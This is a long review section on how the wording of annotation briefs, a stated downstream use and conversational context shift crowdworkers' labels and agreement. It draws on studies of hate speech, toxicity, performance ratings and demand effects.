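For comments, naming the setting seems to have made the feature labels differ more often from the rule group's. The share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%, more than chance would explain. Workers who knew that the issue was whether a comment was respectful may have looked harder for disrespect, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

In the experiment, annotators who learned what the features were for, but still answered the old question, labelled differently from annotators who had to decide whether someone had broken a rule. If the labels will be used to enforce a rule, it is safer for the task brief to show annotators the rule and ask them to apply it.

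The sentence about the setting was mild, though. It mentioned no rule and gave workers no reason to think that anyone would be sent home to change or told to give up a dog. A stronger statement, such as "we will delete every comment you mark", might have had more effect. The experiment can't show what such a statement would do by itself, because only the rule group saw a prohibition, and that group also answered a different question.

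Fleisig and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that telling annotators how their labels will be used affects their judgements, even when the data stay the same. This reading is generous, because the large differences appeared when the researchers changed the question and supplied a rule. When they added only information about the setting, the average labels did not change significantly in two of the four settings.

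### Why the rule group was more forgiving

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly saying that someone broke the dress code may harm that person, while wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes a photograph. Annotators therefore want to be surer before they say that someone broke the code.

The size of the effect depends on how much worse she thinks a false accusation is than a missed violation. If the two are equally bad, she should say yes whenever she is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is three times as bad, she should say yes only when she is more than 75% sure, because at that point a 25% chance of the worse mistake balances a 75% chance of the milder one. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would then tick "large" in the feature group but let the dog stay in the rule group. In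 general, if a false accusation is *c* times as bad, the threshold is *c* / (*c* + 1).

This explanation is plausible, and raters in other fields also become more lenient when their ratings have consequences, as "Leniency, effort and guessing what the requester wants" describes. But it doesn't fit the pattern across the four settings very well. The gaps were smallest for clothing and comments, where the annotator is accusing a person of something, and much larger for meals, where the annotator is judging food. Vague terms such as "high sugar content" may have left more room for leniency, or workers may have thought of the children who would lose their lunch. The settings differ in too many ways to tell. Balagopalan and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the rule and the question the same and vary only the penalty.

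They did test two other explanations on smaller samples of their items. People often respond differently to the same choice when it is worded positively, so the researchers asked whether items complied with the rule instead of whether they violated it. The answers did not differ significantly. They also varied the order of the questions, because an earlier study had found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the likelihood that the defendant had committed the act. Workers' verdicts did not differ significantly between those given before considering the features and those given after. These tests could have missed small effects of either kind.

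The groups may also have contained different kinds of people. The researchers released the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning workers at random, so workers joined whichever condition was available at the time. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and gender, which they knew for only some of the workers. Such differences could have contributed a little, but they would have to be very large to produce gaps of 15 to 20 points between groups of several hundred people.

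### "Is this hate speech?" and "Should it be banned?"

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar comparison in content moderation. In the study, 56 people judged whether each of 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. A randomly chosen 25 of them also saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet.

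| | Called hate speech | Wanted banned |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 40.3% | 17.6% |
| Twitter's definition | 32.6% | 32.6% |

Participants without the definition treated whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be deleted as quite different questions. If a platform had deleted every tweet they labelled as hate speech, it would have removed more than twice as many as they wanted.

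Participants with the definition gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. This makes sense because the definition came from Twitter's rules and listed things that users may not do, so a tweet that met it should be removed by that standard. Participants with the definition wanted to ban a significantly larger share of tweets than those without it (P = 0.01). They also labelled fewer tweets as hate speech, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.26).

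People shown a rule in Ross and colleagues' study were more willing to ban tweets, whereas the rule group in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment found fewer violations. The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Balagopalan and colleagues compared decisions about whether a rule was broken with a count of the features that the rule mentions. Ross and colleagues compared banning decisions made under a written rule with those based only on participants' own views, and many participants did not want to ban tweets that they considered hateful.

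The exact percentages mean little with only 20 tweets, but Americans in two much larger studies were similarly reluctant to support removal. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 5,130 participants in one study and 3,734 in the other posts that were uncivil, intolerant or violently threatening towards various groups. Few participants wanted a platform to act against the uncivil or intolerant posts. Only violent threats against minority groups led a narrow majority to support removing the post or suspending the account.

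Pradel and colleagues varied the kind of post and its target, but did not ask a separate group whether the same posts were toxic. Their results still make it risky to treat "toxic" as meaning "should be removed". A designer who needs labels for both purposes would do better to ask both questions.

### The effect on trained models

A model trained on answers to the wrong question will learn to answer that question. Balagopalan and colleagues showed this by training one set of classifiers on the feature group's labels and another on the rule group's, then testing both on unseen items with the rule group's verdicts as the correct answers.

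The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate in all four settings and more often predicted violations where the rule group saw none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from introducing errors into 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching from feature labels to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while using a larger classifier improved it by 2.12%. However, the comment classifiers varied a lot between training runs, and not every difference was statistically significant.

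These results are from 2023, and the classifiers were small even then. Each learned from part of a set of only 2,000 items, so the loss may be much larger or smaller for the far larger models now in use. But if the training labels contain too many violations, a larger model that learns them more accurately will also reproduce the excess more closely.

Whether there are "too many" depends on what the designer wants. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the rule group as correct because the software is supposed to reproduce people's judgements about violations. A landlord who wanted every large dog reported, even in doubtful cases, might prefer the feature labels.

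Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely train such systems on feature labels because these are cheap and often already available. They recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset also publish the wording annotators saw. If a developer has to use existing training labels, the easiest safeguard is to collect a small test set by asking annotators the question the system will have to answer. That would at least show whether the model is too harsh.

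### Fewer violations, but more agreement?

Balagopalan and colleagues' main findings are about label shift, the difference between conditions in the share of annotators who reported a violation. Their main article doesn't give a kappa or alpha for each condition.

We can't tell from the shift alone which question produces more consistent answers. Suppose 80% of the feature group think a dog breaks the rule, but only 60% of the rule group do. The chance that two annotators from the same group give the same answer is then 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) in the feature group and 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) in the rule group. For a smaller dog, the share might also fall by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, but the chance of a match would rise from 52% to 68%. The overall effect therefore depends on how many items in the batch see agreement rise and how many see it fall.

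Research on toxic language also suggests that more context may not bring more agreement. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) had people relabel texts from three existing datasets and found that a text could receive different labels in different contexts. Their approach, which allowed several labels per text, did not guarantee better agreement between annotators.

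### Changing only the stated use

Few experiments keep the question the same and change only what people are told about how their answers will be used. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), a study of misinformation, is one of them. It asked 984 Americans how much they trusted news websites, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely". Each person rated 30 sites from a pool of 89 that included mainstream outlets, highly partisan ones and sites that mostly published false stories.

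A randomly chosen half of the participants learned that the researchers would share the overall results with Facebook so that it could show content from trusted sites to more users and content from distrusted sites to fewer. The other half were not told this. This design matches the advice to explain the downstream use much more closely, because everyone rated sites from the same pool on the same scale.

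The average rating was only about 0.05 points lower among people told about Facebook, a difference well within chance (P = 0.40). They also distinguished mainstream outlets from the rest just as well. On 60 sites that professional fact-checkers had also rated, the public's ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.87 without the information and 0.88 with it.

However, Epstein and colleagues found slightly larger differences between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings of individual sites among people who knew about Facebook (P = 0.035). Some participants may have raised their ratings of friendly outlets, or lowered their ratings of hostile ones, to influence what other people would see. The two parties' changes cancelled out in the overall average, so a designer who looked only at that average would have missed them.

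This is one of the few pieces of evidence on how a stated use affects consistency, and it suggests that stating the use reduces agreement, at least between the parties. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, the effect was small, and members of the same party may have agreed with each other more than before. On the other hand, the instructions stressed that Facebook would see only overall results, which may have made participants feel that their own answers mattered little. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform ran the survey itself.

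Their result also suggests that the effect of a stated use depends on what annotators want to happen. Most people have no stake in whether a stranger's dog may live in an imaginary apartment building, but many care which news outlets their neighbours read, and they don't all want the same thing. If annotators want different outcomes, telling them that their labels will help decide the outcome gives them a reason to label differently.

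### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

A shared goal can shift everyone's responses in the same direction. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, knowing they would receive a small percentage of the money from one randomly chosen round.

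In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, while 103 others heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $3 or less. They might have hoped for better offers from the AI later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would meet only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who heard nothing about training.

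Participants in the training groups seem to have answered partly as teachers. They gave up a few cents they might otherwise have taken, to show the AI what kind of offer is unacceptable. Chatbot annotators who slipped into Coyne's authority role would be doing much the same.

A bargaining game is very different from labelling texts, and rejecting a bad offer cost participants at most 15 cents. The training groups also saw a webcam icon and a reminder about AI training in every round, which is much more noticeable than a sentence at the top of a task brief. Treiman and colleagues also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. Participants who thought it would copy their choices had a different reason to reject a low offer than those who thought it would learn which offers people accept.

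Researchers have more recently varied what the AI will do. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make these offers could earn more by teaching the AI to accept low ones. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition about fairness than on calculation.

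People can also keep behaving differently after the reason for doing so has gone. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. If annotators do the same, removing the statement of purpose from the brief won't return them to their earlier way of labelling, and a designer comparing two statements of purpose will need different annotators for each.

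## Leniency, effort and guessing what the requester wants

Participants in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues rejected low offers because they wanted an AI to learn fairness. Annotators who don't want to influence the outcome may still react to a stated purpose. Some may avoid harsh labels because the labels now have consequences, some may work harder because the job seems worthwhile, and some may give the answers they think the requester wants. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from managers, people marking medical images and survey respondents, so it applies only indirectly to text labelling.

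### Ratings that count

Companies use performance ratings to decide pay and promotion, give employees feedback and test hiring methods. Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that managers are more generous when pay or promotion depends on the rating. Individual studies had conflicting results, so *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 of them, covering 57,775 ratings. In every study, the researchers had told some raters that their ratings would affect decisions about the employee, and told others that the ratings were for research or employee development.

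Ratings given for pay or promotion were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings given for research, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating given for pay or promotion would be higher than about 60% of those given for research. Jawahar and Williams also estimate that the difference would be 0.32 if the ratings contained no random error. The subgroup results below are corrected for random error in the same way.

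| Larger effect | | Smaller effect | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 | Laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 | Student raters | 0.22 |
| Raters who observed the person directly | 0.41 | Raters who read a description | 0.15 |
| Managers rating their staff | 0.40 | Staff rating their managers | 0.09 |

Some of these comparisons rest on few studies. Only four studies used written descriptions, and the difference between those and direct observation could easily be chance. The other three differences are significant only on a one-sided test, and they probably overlap, since most real managers rate people in real workplaces. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a manager who gives a low rating may have to defend it to the employee, keep working with that person, or see someone she likes lose a pay rise.

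A crowdworker will never meet the author of a comment, so she has none of these problems. The right-hand side of the table is therefore a better guide to paid labelling than the left. Suppose annotators who don't know the purpose call 30% of comments toxic. If leniency towards authors worked as it does in appraisal, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would reduce that to about 22%, but a shift of 0.09 only to about 27%.

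Annotators may not become more lenient at all. The effect varied so much between appraisal studies that Jawahar and Williams put the plausible range of true effects at −0.46 to 1.11, so in some settings raters may be harsher when the ratings count. A manager who rates generously usually pleases the employee she is rating, whereas an annotator who is lenient towards the author of a nasty comment leaves its target to put up with it. If the task brief mentions protecting users, the annotator may think of the target first.

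### Leniency and agreement

Generous ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Two managers who give nearly everyone a four or a five will often agree, but their ratings do little to distinguish good employees from bad ones. Jawahar and Williams warn researchers that generous ratings narrow the range, and advise them to collect new ratings for research where they can.

Greguras, Robie and colleagues (2003) studied this problem more directly in *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose*, using ratings that people had received from colleagues and subordinates. Some ratings were for development and others were for administrative decisions. The researchers used generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in ratings among its sources. Some of the variation reflects real differences between the people rated, and the rest comes from sources such as raters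 who are generous to everyone, raters who favour particular people, and random error.

When subordinates gave the ratings, differences between the people rated explained a significantly larger share of the variation in developmental ratings than in administrative ones. When colleagues gave them, the purpose made no difference to that share. Under both purposes, differences between raters explained considerably more of the variation than differences between the people rated.

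The share of variance in ratings due to real differences between the people rated is roughly the correlation to expect between two raters who judge the same people. Suppose, with invented figures, that this share is 25% when ratings are for development and 15% when they are for promotion. The average of four developmental ratings would then have a reliability of 0.57 (4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25)). A company would need about eight promotion ratings per person to match that reliability.

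In the earlier table, staff rating their managers were hardly more generous when the ratings counted. Together with the result for subordinates, which comes from a different sample, this suggests that the purpose of ratings can make them less consistent without changing the average much. Some subordinates may inflate their ratings to please the boss, while others lower theirs to retaliate.

If all annotators become more lenient, percentage agreement will usually rise on a task where most items are already acceptable, because they will agree on accepting more of the doubtful ones. If only some become more lenient, their labels will differ more from everyone else's.

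### Working harder on something that matters

The best evidence on effort comes from Mechanical Turk, the same marketplace that Huang and colleagues surveyed. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark objects in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumour cells. A second group's video gave the same practical instructions but called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. A third group watched the second video and was also told that nobody would keep their labels. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image and one cent less for each image after that, down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

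| | Told about tumour cells | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Telling workers the purpose clearly increased how much they did. Those told they were labelling tumour cells were more likely to start and considerably more likely to reach five images, even though their hourly earnings fell as they continued at the lower rates. Chandler and Kapelner say their results parallel those of an earlier laboratory experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2008), in which students did tasks such as assembling Lego with more or less sense of purpose.

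Chandler and Kapelner found no clear gain in accuracy. The gain in the table is 2.5 percentage points, but that figure gives every worker equal weight, however many images they labelled. When the researchers analysed the images individually and allowed for country, the gain was 0.7 points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4, so it could easily have been chance. American workers may have improved by about 4 points, although this result was significant only after further adjustments, and Indian workers did not improve at all. Telling people that their work would be thrown away did lower accuracy, by about 7 points.

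A designer who wants more careful labels may gain more by not letting workers think the labels will go unused than by describing a noble cause. Workers who were told nothing about the purpose had no reason to think their work was pointless, and most already took care.

A stated purpose that persuades workers to label more images could also lower average accuracy. Accuracy was 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, perhaps because people who kept going that long were rushing.

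Stating the purpose could also change who does the labelling. Finding tumours, the purpose given in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, is uncontroversial, but a job described as removing hate speech might attract people who care strongly about hate speech and put off people who distrust moderation. Those who stayed might agree with each other more because they were more alike, even if the purpose had not changed anyone's judgement. That would be a problem for a project that wants a cross-section of opinion. Researchers can detect this effect in an experiment by counting how many people drop out under each brief and asking everyone a few background questions before they see the brief.

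A more basic difference between the tumour task and subjective labelling is that each cell has a true position. Two people who look harder will get closer to that position, and therefore to each other. On a subjective item, effort can remove misreadings and stray clicks, but not differences in values. The extra agreement from effort is nearly always worth having, but it may be small.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stating the purpose. The first group was thanked and told that the objects were cells, which may have made the objects easier to recognise. Workers in that group also heard words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before they labelled anything, and kept seeing reminders on the screen. One line in a task brief saying that the labels will improve a company's chatbot is unlikely to have as much effect.

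### Guessing what the requester wants

Psychologists call it an "experimenter demand effect" when participants change their behaviour to produce what they think the researcher hopes to find. Annotators could do the same. If a brief mentions a hate speech filter, they might infer that the requester expects plenty of hate speech, and those who want their work approved might flag doubtful comments as hateful.

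Evidence suggests that small cues can change answers. Norenzayan and Schwarz (1999) asked people to explain a mass murder on a questionnaire whose letterhead presented the researcher as either a personality psychologist or a social scientist. People who thought they were answering a personality psychologist put more weight on the killer's character, while those who thought they were answering a social scientist put more weight on circumstances.

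Yet when researchers reveal their hypothesis, people often don't change their behaviour to support it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people chose between news stories from different outlets. Some respondents read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, some read that the researchers expected the opposite, and the rest were given no hypothesis. Neither message shifted people's choices towards what the researchers said they expected. Across all the surveys, revealing the hypothesis did not on average strengthen the result it predicted.

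Later studies reached similar conclusions. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis and found no effect on how participants shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a social group. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, pushed participants hard in opposite directions but found very little response in a laboratory or on two online platforms. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told people what the researchers hoped for in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the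 potential impact of these effects is limited.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and finds a small average shift towards the hypothesis, of 0.21 standard deviations. But the effect expected in a new study ranges from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. A designer therefore can't assume that annotators will ignore a hint about what the requester wants, or that those who respond to it will try to help.

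### Why both results can be right

Respondents could adapt to the letterhead and still answer honestly. A murder has causes in both the killer's character and his circumstances, and they could mention the ones that interested the researchers, as people do in conversation. To help Mummolo and Peterson after learning their hypothesis, however, respondents would have had to choose a news story they didn't want to read. A statement of purpose is often more like the letterhead, since it helps annotators decide which of several reasonable meanings of "toxic" is relevant.

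The two studies also measured different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether revealing the hypothesis changed the *gap* between two versions of an experiment. In another of their surveys, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article stressed free speech. If knowing the hypothesis had made everyone 10 points more willing to allow the rally, the gap between the versions would have stayed the same and the test would have detected no effect. In a labelling project, a 10-point rise across all items would be a large shift in the labels. The null result is therefore less reassuring for people who collect labels than for people who run survey experiments.

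Another reason is that many respondents didn't take in what they were told. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. A hint about the topic, which is closer to the usual mild statement of purpose, raised it by 5 or 6. Mummolo and Peterson mention inattention as one explanation for their results, and Gaurav Sood thinks it may be the main one, according to the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019). If one person in five takes in a message and shifts by half a standard deviation, the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

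Annotators may pay closer attention than this, because they apply the same brief to hundreds of items and a requester can make them pass a quiz on it first, as Chandler and Kapelner did. They may also have more to gain from correctly guessing what the requester wants. When Mummolo and Peterson offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, it sometimes shifted Mechanical Turk workers' answers in that direction. It increased the effect by 14 points in an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. The bonus made no difference in samples from a commercial survey company, whose respondents seemed less attentive, and had no detectable effect across all the experiments combined.

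Ordinary survey respondents get paid whichever opinion they give, but annotators often don't, because many requesters reject work that fails hidden check items or differs too much from the majority. Their position is more like the bonus group's, although they have to infer the wanted answer. Demand effects in paid labelling could therefore be larger than the survey results suggest, particularly when the brief hints at an answer and pay depends on giving it.

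### Agreement from a shared bias

A small invented example shows how differently these reactions can affect the usual measures. Suppose 30 of 100 comments break a forum's rule, and two annotators each judge any given comment correctly 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. The forum then tells them what the labels are for, and they react in one of three ways:

- They take more care, and are right 90% of the time.
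- They become lenient. They can tell good comments from bad about as well as before, but want to be surer before flagging one, so they catch half of the violations and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless comments.
- They decide that the forum mainly wants to get rid of swearing, and flag all 40 comments that contain a swear word. Only 18 of those break the rule.

| | Before | More care | Leniency | Swear words |
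|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 68% | 82% | 78% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Violations each annotator catches, of 30 | 24 | 27 | 15 | 18 |
| Harmless comments each flags, of 70 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 | 22 |

All three reactions raise percentage agreement, but only more care improves the labels in every respect. Leniency might suit a forum that strongly prefers not to remove innocent comments, but lenient annotators miss half the violations. The slight fall in kappa is some sign of these missed violations.

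Kappa can't detect the mistake about the swear words, because both annotators made the same wrong guess about what the forum wants. Asking them to label the comments again wouldn't reveal it either, since they would give the same answers. Finding it would require comparing their labels with those of someone who knew the rule, or reading the flagged comments.

Whether annotators should think about what the requester wants depends on their role. In what Coyne calls extension, they stand in for the designers, so their job is to work out what the designers want. The swear-word annotators got this wrong, and a clearer rule would correct them. In an opinion survey, even a correct guess does harm, because the designer gets back her own view and may mistake it for the public's.

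Stating a task's purpose can lower agreement if only some annotators read it, even when everyone who reads it responds in the same way. Suppose 90% of annotators who miss the purpose would call a comment toxic, but only 10% of those who read it would. Two people from the same group would give the same label 82% of the time. If half the annotators read the purpose and half skip it, two people chosen at random would agree only 50% of the time.

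## Showing the surrounding text or saying that a passage is an excerpt

Even annotators who fully understand what the labels are for can misread a comment taken out of its thread. The task brief can say that the comment is an excerpt, or the screen can show the rest of the conversation. Huang and colleagues recommend at least telling annotators that it is an excerpt. Many projects do neither. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that most systems for detecting toxic or hateful comments still work on isolated messages.

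Saying that a passage is an excerpt gives annotators less information than showing the surrounding text. An annotator who learns that "They should have put him down years ago" is an excerpt knows that something is missing, but not whether "him" is a dog. She might choose "unsure" if the task allows it, look harder for an innocent reading, or guess as before. Two annotators might also imagine different threads, so the notice could make them disagree when both would otherwise have taken the comment at face value.

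The experiments described below all vary what annotators see, and none includes a group that was only told it was reading an excerpt. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke came closest in *Context Does Matter* (2024). They asked crowdworkers whether a film recommendation was relevant to the user's request, "considering the context of the dialogue", but showed one group none of the earlier dialogue. Those workers probably realised that something was missing. They rated more recommendations as relevant than workers who saw the earlier dialogue, apparently because they had no evidence against the recommendations. No group thought it was seeing everything, so the result can't show the effect of telling annotators that a passage is an excerpt. It suggests, though, that people who know they lack context may still lean towards one answer.

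### Whether comments look worse in context

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge whether they were toxic. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment (the parent). Three workers from each group judged each comment.

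When annotators saw the parent comment, the share of comments labelled toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. Thirteen labels changed (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to not toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a significant rise, but nine against four is weak evidence that seeing the parent makes toxic labels more likely. If changes were equally likely either way, at least nine of the thirteen would be to toxic about 13% of the time. Their larger dataset gives better evidence. Workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without the parent, and 1.5% of a different 10,000 with it. That difference is far too big to be chance, but the two groups of workers also differed.

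Some of the thirteen changes may also have had nothing to do with context. Three new workers would give a few comments a different majority label even if they saw the same thing as the first three. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not measure how many labels would change this way.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They took 10,000 posts, each already labelled without context by ten annotators, and showed each one with its parent post to five new annotators. A post's toxicity score was the share of its annotators who called it toxic. With the parent in view, the score fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. When they converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% did not change.

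Context mostly made posts seem less toxic in this study, whereas in the 2020 study it had made them seem more toxic. Xenos and colleagues nevertheless call their result consistent with the earlier one. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) wrongly cites both papers as finding more toxicity in context. Both summaries make the evidence seem more uniform than it is.

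The 24.3% is also partly an effect of group size. If every annotator had a 3% chance of calling any post toxic, with or without the parent, at least one annotator would flag a given post 26% of the time in a group of ten, but only 14% in a group of five. The score would then fall for about 23% of posts and rise for about 14%, even though context had no effect. Real posts differ from each other, and Xenos and colleagues found a wider gap than this, so the parent posts probably did lower some scores, but we can't tell how many from this comparison.

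Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, controlled better for differences between annotators. They collected three labels for each of 8,018 tweets, showing workers the preceding tweets. About three months later, they had the same pool of workers label the tweets alone. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it.

*Graphically Speaking* (2025) contrasts this result with the Wikipedia one. The contrast shrinks if we separate the comments that seemed toxic on their own from those that didn't. We can do this for the tweets because *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) counted the labels that changed. In total, 1,070 labels changed, or 13% (the paper gives 12%), and 81% of the changes were from abusive to not abusive.

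| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or abusive without context | 11 of 250 | 1,472 of 8,018 |
| Of these, acceptable with context | 4 (36%) | about 870 (59%) |
| Of the others, toxic or abusive with context | 9 of 239 (4%) | about 200 of 6,546 (3%) |

In both studies, a large share of the comments that had looked bad on their own looked acceptable in context, and a small share of the rest looked bad. Wikipedia editors are mostly polite, so few of their comments had looked toxic on their own, and more labels changed to toxic than away from it. If 18% of the Wikipedia comments had looked toxic on their own and context had changed labels at the same rates, the toxic share would have fallen to about 15%.

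The Wikipedia column is based on very few comments, and chance changes would also affect a larger share of the rarer label. The mix of comments doesn't explain everything either. When Ljubešić and colleagues had annotators label YouTube comments about the COVID-19 pandemic, the share labelled unacceptable rose from about 26% in isolation to 28% in context, even though many comments looked unacceptable in isolation and could have been cleared by context. A designer therefore can't predict which way labels will shift just from knowing that context was added.

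The effect of context also depends on the kind of label. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had crowdworkers sort 6,846 Reddit comments into hate, neutral, and counter-hate (challenging hate in another comment). Some workers also saw the parent comment. Of the comments they labelled counter-hate, workers who did not see the parent labelled 26% counter-hate, 55% neutral and 19% hate. It is hard to tell that a comment opposes hate without knowing what it replies to.

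The percentages that Yu and colleagues report imply that about 38% of annotations changed across all three labels. That is a large share, but their abstract wrongly says "most". "Found the short guy!", for example, looks neutral by itself but reads as a jibe when the parent comment is by a man of average height complaining about plane seats. Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hateful words, so both the comments and their parent comments were much more heated than a random sample from Wikipedia.

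### Why the labels changed

Without context, the workers who labelled tweets for Menini and colleagues relied heavily on swear words. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and workers calling it abusive was 0.77 when they saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw it with its thread. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" sounds like the end of a quarrel, but the tweet before it shows that the user was joking back to a friend who had joked about a phone call he was dreading.

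Workers who share this shortcut may agree less with each other once context leads them to drop it, even though their labels improve. The invented forum annotators in "Leniency, effort and guessing what the requester wants" are another example.

Some of the changes were not improvements. One of the three authors read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and classified the reasons:

| Reason for the change | Share |
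|---|---|
| The context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| Workers made a mistake when they saw the tweet alone | 21% |
| Workers made a mistake when they saw the context, perhaps because it misled them | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the label was arbitrary | 14% |

By this count, context was needed for about 7% of all the tweets. The classification is one person's opinion, and some of it is debatable. For example, one tweet of the third kind called a politician "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers flagged it when they saw it alone, but not when they saw that it came from a conversation accusing him of sexual assault. Anuchitanukul and colleagues count that as an error because they think the tweet is toxic whatever came before. Someone else might think the accusation excuses the insult, in which case the workers weren't misled.

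The tweets in the last row usually had short threads that referred to events outside the conversation. Showing annotators the thread didn't help because it didn't contain the information they needed.

Showing annotators a longer thread doesn't obviously change their labels more. Menini and colleagues report that workers who saw the earlier tweets labelled 12% of tweets abusive in threads with one earlier tweet, and 6% in threads with six or more. When the tweets were shown alone, the figures were 20% and 14%, so the drop was about 8 percentage points in both groups.

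### Whether annotators agree more

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about agreement. Menini and colleagues report agreement only for the round with context. Yu and colleagues removed the annotators who seemed least competent until alpha reached 0.6, so that figure reflects their cut-off. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found almost the same alpha without context (0.72) as with it (0.70), but they measured it on only 123 texts. If those were typical of the larger dataset, only one or two were toxic, and alpha would depend almost entirely on how annotators labelled those.

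Ljubešić and colleagues designed their experiment to measure agreement. Ten students who had already labelled tens of thousands of comments were given 10,759 YouTube comments and replies to label, first in whole discussion threads and then, two weeks later, as isolated comments in random order. In each round, two students labelled each comment on a four-step scale from acceptable to violent, and no student labelled the same comment twice. Because the threads came first, any benefit from practice would favour the isolated comments.

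Eight of the ten students agreed with their colleagues more when they had context. The median alpha was 0.62 with context and 0.58 without it. Context raised the median by about 0.05 for replies, but by only about 0.01 for comments that started a discussion. One would expect this difference if context helped by supplying missing facts, because a reply usually depends more on what came before. The reported P value of 0.014 somewhat overstates the significance, because agreement between two students counts towards both of their scores, so the ten figures are not independent. This is still the best evidence that context can raise agreement on hate speech, but the improvement is small.

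Context completely changed the labels of a few comments. One comment, under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, suggested disinfecting the room with a bomb. Both students who saw only the comment thought it acceptable, while both who knew which room it referred to called it violent. Such a case barely affects average agreement across thousands of comments, especially since both pairs agreed, but a platform would want to know about it.

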